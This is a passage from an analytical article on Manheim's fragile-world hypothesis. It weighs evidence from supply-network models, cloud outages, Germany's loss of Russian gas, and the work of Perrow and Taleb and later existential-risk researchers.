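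The 23% is a short-term estimate that holds only if no other firm replaces the lost supply and demand. The worst losses rose to about 42% when Diem and colleagues assumed that every input was essential to every firm, and the group of extremely risky firms disappeared when they assumed that no input was essential. The simulation also leaves out imports, which could spread foreign shocks to Hungary but could also replace a failed supplier's goods.

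### When computer networks fail

Manheim treats it as a fact that computer networks are not fragile, at least against the faults their designers expected. Several large outages since he wrote suggest that this claim needs qualification. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes more recent cases, including three of those below.

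| Outage | What went wrong | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update crashed computers | Hours to days |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Automated software deleted an internal address record | About 15 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized file crashed traffic-handling software | About 6 hours |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A cleanup job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses | About 6 hours |
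| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | A cable fault cut the power, and a misconfigured controller prolonged the failure | About 6 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A dormant bug overwhelmed servers | Over 24 hours |

The Microsoft outage resembles a small-scale complexity overhang. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the company had installed the faulty update in July. Its load tests missed the bug because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the effect was weaker. Microsoft (2026) reported that three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams service had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak.

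Each time a server froze, its traffic passed automatically to a working one, and the bug soon froze that one too. Redundancy that was supposed to contain the failure spread it instead, and within two hours over four-fifths of the servers had stopped responding. Constantin adds that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they came back, a mild real-world example of the restart problem in Manheim's draft. The usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change several months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

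ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) describes an outage that drew reports of trouble from 74 countries and territories within an hour. A judge in Manchester sent jurors home. British police could not receive crime reports online, but they could fall back on an older system and asked people to phone in urgent reports. Microsoft announced full restoration on 14 November, two days after the trouble began.

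These cases are good evidence that failures can be correlated, but they are poor evidence for irreversible collapse, since every service came back within hours or days. They may also make recovery look easier than it would be in a wider collapse, because the engineers generally had electricity, telephones and undamaged equipment. Repairs were harder after drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but Haranas reports that customers moved their work to Amazon data centres elsewhere. They might not be able to do that in a worldwide failure.

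### How well economies substitute

Germany's loss of Russian gas is a larger test of how people respond to losing an essential input. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That March, a group of economists that included Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick estimated that an immediate halt would cost Germany 0.5% to 3% of its GDP. Opponents of an embargo warned of mass unemployment and industrial collapse. Russia reduced its deliveries over the summer and stopped pipeline supplies to Germany at the end of August.

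Moll, Schularick and Georg Zachmann looked back at the episode in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany bought gas from other countries and cut its own consumption by about 20%. Energy-intensive industries produced much less, but total industrial production fell only slightly, and the country had a mild recession over the winter. Two of the three economists had taken part in the debate they were judging, but the predicted industrial collapse plainly did not happen.

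This is the main evidence against the first precondition, because many people had thought German industry could not replace gas. It also suggests that trade links can protect an economy as well as make it vulnerable. Manheim could answer that Germany had months to prepare, and that foreign suppliers and the rest of its infrastructure were still working. The German case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that losing one vital input must ruin a country, but much weaker evidence against the danger of several systems failing quickly worldwide.

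### From collapse to extinction

Even a complete collapse of modern infrastructure might leave many people alive. In the 2018 draft, Manheim accepts that a complexity overhang alone is "insufficient to create existential risks". He expects that some self-sufficient group with enough genetic diversity to continue would survive even if food supplies failed almost everywhere.

Manheim relies on conflict to explain how collapse would lead to extinction. He expects the collapse to be gradual enough to cause shortages, during which desperate people would take huge risks to seize what small surviving groups have. The more connected the world is, the less likely those groups are to escape notice. The archived 2020 paper omits this passage and doesn't explain how a collapse would kill the last survivors.

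Manheim does not address a weakness in the argument from conflict. Raiders need fuel, ships, communications and food to reach remote communities, all of which become scarcer as the collapse deepens. A slow collapse leaves more time for raids, but also for learning to farm without modern inputs. Conflict could kill a great many people without reaching every island and mountain valley.

In a 2020 article for the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on global catastrophes, considered disasters that would kill between 50% and 99.99% of humanity and judged direct extinction unlikely in every case. Even the worst would leave about 800,000 people alive.

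Survivors of a collapse might still never rebuild an advanced civilization, which many researchers would count as an existential catastrophe even without extinction. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and colleagues distinguish survivors who return to industry from those who remain farmers or foragers. Path dependence matters more for recovery than for survival, because survivors would have to recreate tools and skills that their ancestors had discarded. But they would also have advantages that the first industrial societies lacked, such as scrap metal, books about industrial machines and the knowledge that such machines are possible.

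*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years, in which civilization can repeatedly collapse and recover. Civilization is technologically active for 38% to 100% of its lifespan, depending on the scenario. The results depend most on how fast people use up resources and what share of resources is available again after a collapse. This gives some support to preparing for recovery as well as trying to prevent collapse.

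The model cannot be used to judge whether recovery is likely, because it assumes that every collapse is followed by recovery after a set delay. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the recovery values to explore different possibilities, not from observation. One scenario, "Sword of Damocles", describes a high-technology society prone to cascading failures. It has a 0.5% yearly risk of a catastrophic shock, which makes at least one collapse within 1,000 years more than 99% likely. After each collapse, the society keeps about 40% of its technology and starts again after roughly 50 years. The scenario resembles Manheim's hypothesis in that collapse is nearly certain, but it never leads to extinction.

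## Relation to Perrow and Taleb, and reception in existential-risk research

Manheim's argument resembles the work of two better-known writers on risk, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the former options trader Nassim Taleb, but the archived paper cites Perrow only once and never cites Taleb. The Perrow citation, in a passage about disposable smartphones, supports the point that people must often accept a risk instead of avoiding it. Manheim credits a more important idea, that efficient and complex systems tend to be tightly coupled, to a book on financial crises by the risk manager Richard Bookstaber, who took it from Perrow.

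### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that a technology that combines interactive complexity with tight coupling will have some accidents however well people run it. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack between parts that a failure in one quickly reaches the next. In a system with both, small faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

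| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices | Universities |

Perrow's main case was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened and then stuck. The control-room indicator registered only the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

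Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some other technologies, and tolerate and improve the rest. Manheim's single citation of him reflects only the last of these positions.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied by studying organizations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They attributed this safety to constant training, overlapping checks, and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem decide, whatever their rank. The political scientist Scott Sagan then examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons. No warhead had detonated by accident, but he found enough near misses to side largely with Perrow.

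Some engineers reject both positions. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the findings about reliable organizations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, is more confident than Perrow that people can manage the features he worried about.

The Berkeley reply has less force against Manheim than against Perrow. An aircraft carrier has a captain who can order drills and change procedures, but nobody commands farming, power, finance and communications as a whole. Perrow's theory, however, gives Manheim only limited support. Bourrier (2011) points out that the theory applies to very few accidents and that Perrow himself was very restrictive about its use. Civilization is complex, but much of it is loosely coupled. A power grid can fail in seconds, whereas Germany had months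 to replace Russian gas. Manheim's argument depends on firms continuing to remove this kind of slack.

Manheim also makes two claims that Perrow's theory does not contain. He argues that the danger grows as people connect more systems, and that people eventually lose the ability to do without those systems. By contrast, a nuclear plant with an unchanged design can have what Perrow calls a normal accident in any year without growing more fragile, and a government can close the plant afterwards.

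### Measuring fragility

Taleb's work offers something Manheim's paper lacks, which is a way to measure fragility. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, start from outcomes that vary, such as a country's yearly income. Let Ω be a central reference level, K a much lower level that counts as a disaster, and f(x) the probability density of each outcome x. Two quantities then describe the bad outcomes:

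- The total expected shortfall is s = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, taken over all outcomes below Ω.
- The disaster shortfall is ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) f(x) dx, taken only over outcomes below K.

Fragility is the rate at which ξ rises as s rises, or ∂ξ/∂s. If this rate is 0.8, 80% of any small increase in expected shortfall comes from disasters. Something is fragile in this sense if slightly more variation in its surroundings greatly increases ruin.

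Few people know the probabilities well enough to calculate this directly. Taleb and Douady therefore prove that an object exposed to outside stress is fragile when the harm accelerates with the size of the shock. Suppose harm is the square of the shock. Ten shocks of size 1 do 10 units of harm, but one shock of size 10 does 100. Variation also increases harm. A steady stress of 5 does 25 units each time, while a stress that alternates between 0 and 10 does 50 on average, even though the average stress is the same.

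They argue that anything that has survived for long must respond to harm in roughly this way. The earth has close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If each one damaged a house in proportion to the earthquake's strength, the house would already have fallen down.

Their test for fragility is to vary the stress and see whether the harm accelerates. The table applies this test to Buldyrev and colleagues' model of power stations and computers, with an average of four links per node. The calculation comes from neither paper.

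| Nodes that fail at first | Nodes out of action in a single network | Nodes out of action in a fully coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 16% |
| 20% | 24% | 29% |
| 40% | 47% | 100% |

When the initial loss doubles from 20% to 40%, the damage roughly doubles in the single network but more than triples in the coupled pair, so coupling has made the system more fragile by Taleb's standard. But when the loss doubles from 10% to 20%, damage roughly doubles in both, so someone who had seen only those losses would have found little difference between the two. This supports Manheim's assumption that fragility is hard to detect. It also shows a limit of Taleb's test, since people who have experienced only small shocks may get little warning of an abrupt threshold.

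Manheim could still have used such a measure to test his 2018 claim about ever-smaller shocks. Engineers could apply it to simulations of real power grids or supply networks instead of waiting for a catastrophe. Without such a measure, a claim that fragility is rising rests on examples and arguments about incentives.

### The danger of calm

Taleb also argues that suppressing small disturbances leads to large ones later. In an interview with The Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014), he pointed out that stock markets have many small variations but few crashes, and said that trying to reduce the small variations can cause a crash. He would rather have many small problems than one large one.

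Taleb and Treverton (2015), in *The Calm Before the Storm*, list five sources of fragility in countries: centralized government, an undiversified economy, high debt, a lack of political change, and no record of surviving past shocks. In their view, centralization makes things run more smoothly but concentrates turmoil in "fewer but more severe episodes". They argue that Syria looked stable before 2011 because its government suppressed conflict, while Lebanon's constant turmoil was a sign of strength.

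Events since then give this theory a mixed record. Venezuela, which Taleb and Treverton called fragile, suffered an economic collapse. They considered Saudi Arabia "an easy call" for extreme fragility, mainly because it depended on oil, but its monarchy survived when the oil price fell from over $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in January 2016. Lebanon defaulted on its debt in 2020, and its currency lost over 90% of its value. Taleb and Treverton had included heavy debt among their markers and warned that these could not show with high confidence whether a country was stable, but Lebanon's history of turmoil did not protect it.

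Manheim's argument about rare failures leads to the same prediction as Taleb's, that suppressing small failures makes the remaining ones worse, but through a different mechanism. Taleb thinks small shocks can strengthen a system, a property he calls antifragility. Manheim is more concerned about what people build during the quiet periods. If people added no new dependencies during those periods, Manheim's complexity overhang would not grow, but Taleb would still expect them to become less able to cope.

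Their remedies also conflict. Manheim thinks effective global governance could plausibly reduce the danger a great deal, whereas Taleb and Treverton think centralized decision-making creates fragility everywhere except in the military. They can point to countries that recovered from severe shocks and learned from them, such as South Korea after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. But a global, irreversible collapse would leave no other civilization to learn from it.

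### From hazards to vulnerabilities

Some existential-risk researchers had asked for more attention to weak systems before Manheim published. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, object to the field's focus on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

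A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the affected society, such as poorly built houses, and exposure is the contact between the two, as when people build those houses in an earthquake zone. Someone who studies only earthquakes will overlook that building stronger houses, or building them elsewhere, can also save lives.

Liu and colleagues count "normal accidents" in technological systems among the hidden vulnerabilities. They also sort vulnerabilities by whether people have them simply by existing, by failing to act, through negligence, or on purpose. Several of their examples of negligence resemble Manheim's, including centralized power grids, crops with little genetic variety, and the Spectre flaws in computer chips. Manheim's archived paper does not cite their work.

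Their legal approach suggests a remedy that Manheim neglects. He is right that police cannot prevent fragility by looking for people who intend to kill, but negligence does not require bad intentions. Courts and regulators could require firms to take reasonable care over dangerous dependencies. Such rules would work best where someone can foresee the harm, so they would do less about the hidden fragility that worries Manheim most.

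Arnscheidt and colleagues develop this approach and make the most substantial use of Manheim's paper. Their framework has four parts. A hazard sets off a catastrophe, vulnerability determines how bad it can become, and amplification enlarges the damage. The fourth part, latent risk, is a danger that present actions create but that becomes active only if circumstances change. For example, people might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a collapse then stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly.

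They cite Manheim for three points:

- **Irreplaceable infrastructure:** catastrophes may be worse than in the past partly because people could not replace critical systems.
- **Irreversible complexity:** people lose the equipment and knowledge that older methods required.
- **Latent risk:** the loss of simpler alternatives does little harm now but could leave survivors of a collapse unable to recover.

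They cite Perrow with the second point, for the claim that complex combinations of people and technology cause cascading failures that are hard to prevent. They connect the two arguments more directly than Manheim did.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that greater connection, less diversity and more dependence on technology protect people from many smaller disruptions but make global catastrophe more likely and potentially more severe. They illustrate this with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Arnscheidt and colleagues do not adopt Manheim's claim that collapse becomes nearly certain.

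In one passage they write that increases in complexity "are often irreversible", citing Manheim. In another, they say only what would follow if rising complexity led to the loss of simpler alternatives. The conditional wording is safer because Manheim gives examples of irreversibility from farming and software but does not measure how often it happens.

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) grouped 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" by the references they share, and identified ten relevant clusters. None is devoted to systemic risk. Around a quarter of each year's publications focus on artificial intelligence. Jehn and colleagues cite Manheim's paper as a link between the field and research on systemic risk, and they recommend more such links.

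Researchers may still study the subject despite the missing cluster. The search could find only documents that use one of the two phrases, and many researchers on supply chains or power grids have no reason to use either. Other clusters also contain related work, such as studies of how people would eat if the electrical grid failed worldwide.

Jehn and colleagues summarize Manheim as arguing that the complexity of the modern world is a major risk in itself, because highly complex systems tend to be fragile. Their summary omits the most distinctive parts of his hypothesis, which are the rise over time, the irreversibility and the near-certainty of collapse. Researchers have so far cited the paper more than they have tested it. The citations also come from a small group. Three people worked on both reviews, and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the one by Arnscheidt and colleagues, had given Manheim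 early feedback on his paper.

### Polycrisis and a weaker hypothesis

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, covers the hypothesis and "polycrisis" on a single topic page, *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*. The page takes its definition from Michael Lawrence, Scott Janzwood and Thomas Homer-Dixon, who say a global polycrisis happens when crises in several global systems become so entangled that they significantly damage humanity's prospects and do more harm together than they would separately.

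The idea of a polycrisis overlaps with Manheim's hypothesis, since close connections between systems can cause both a polycrisis and the fragility he describes. But a polycrisis need not involve technology that grows steadily more fragile. A war, a bad harvest and a debt crisis could make one another worse even if every system involved were easy to replace. Four of the ten posts listed on the page belong to a series about declining energy supplies, which is a different concern from Manheim's.

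The page also describes a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which collapse is not inevitable, but longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, may need to worry about it as much as extinction. It gives three reasons: rebuilding advanced technology even once might be very difficult, each further collapse could make the next recovery harder, and a rebuilt society might have much worse values than the present one.

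This avoids Manheim's least supported claim, but it requires judging how often collapse would do permanent damage. Suppose collapse is ten times as likely as extinction this century. If one collapse in ten permanently prevents recovery, and that loss is as bad as extinction, the two risks matter equally. If the figure is one in a thousand, extinction matters a hundred times as much. Collapse would matter more if a rebuilt society had worse values, although it could also turn out better.

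### The demand for a concrete path

Sceptics have asked how a cascade of failures would kill everyone. They pressed this point when the forum discussed John Halstead's 2022 report on climate change and debated whether indirect and systemic effects could make warming an existential risk. The question is reasonable, because researchers can describe how an engineered virus might cause extinction and estimate the chance of each step, whereas "systemic collapse" may refer only to a fear that many things will go wrong together.

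Advocates of a systemic approach reply that the demand assumes too simple a picture. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a conference talk posted on the forum in November 2022, criticises effective altruists for treating each danger as essentially independent. The conference's app let people list AI, nuclear security, climate change or biosecurity as an interest, but not systemic risk or vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that nobody can know all the connections in the global system, so people should expect sudden surprises.

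Uncertainty about connections is a good reason not to demand an exact prediction, but the hypothesis still needs at least a rough scenario. Without one, that uncertainty could justify almost any level of fear, and funders cannot compare fragility with other dangers or choose where to intervene.

Arnscheidt and colleagues sketch how a catastrophe could lead to extinction without making the whole earth uninhabitable, though they call extinction "a high bar" and accept that all such reasoning is speculative. Without industrial farming, the population would fall sharply, and the survivors might live in isolated groups. A group that became too small could then die out. The minimum size for survival might be much larger than genetics alone would suggest, because people in very small groups find it harder to cooperate effectively.

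Isolation makes each group of survivors weaker, but it also makes their failures more independent. If 20 groups each have an 80% chance of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If one shared cause decides the fate of every group, the chance is 80%. Broken infrastructure is an unlikely shared cause at that stage, since isolated survivors no longer depend on the same infrastructure. Extinction is more plausible if something else, such as a long cold period after a nuclear war, threatens all the groups at once.

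### A similar argument about artificial intelligence

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed an argument with a similar structure. As Jehn and colleagues summarize it, she calls for more attention to "accumulative" risk, in which threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up gradually until they lead to irreversible collapse. Her argument, like Manheim's, does not require a single catastrophic invention or event, but it concerns threats and weaknesses from one technology rather than dependencies among many.
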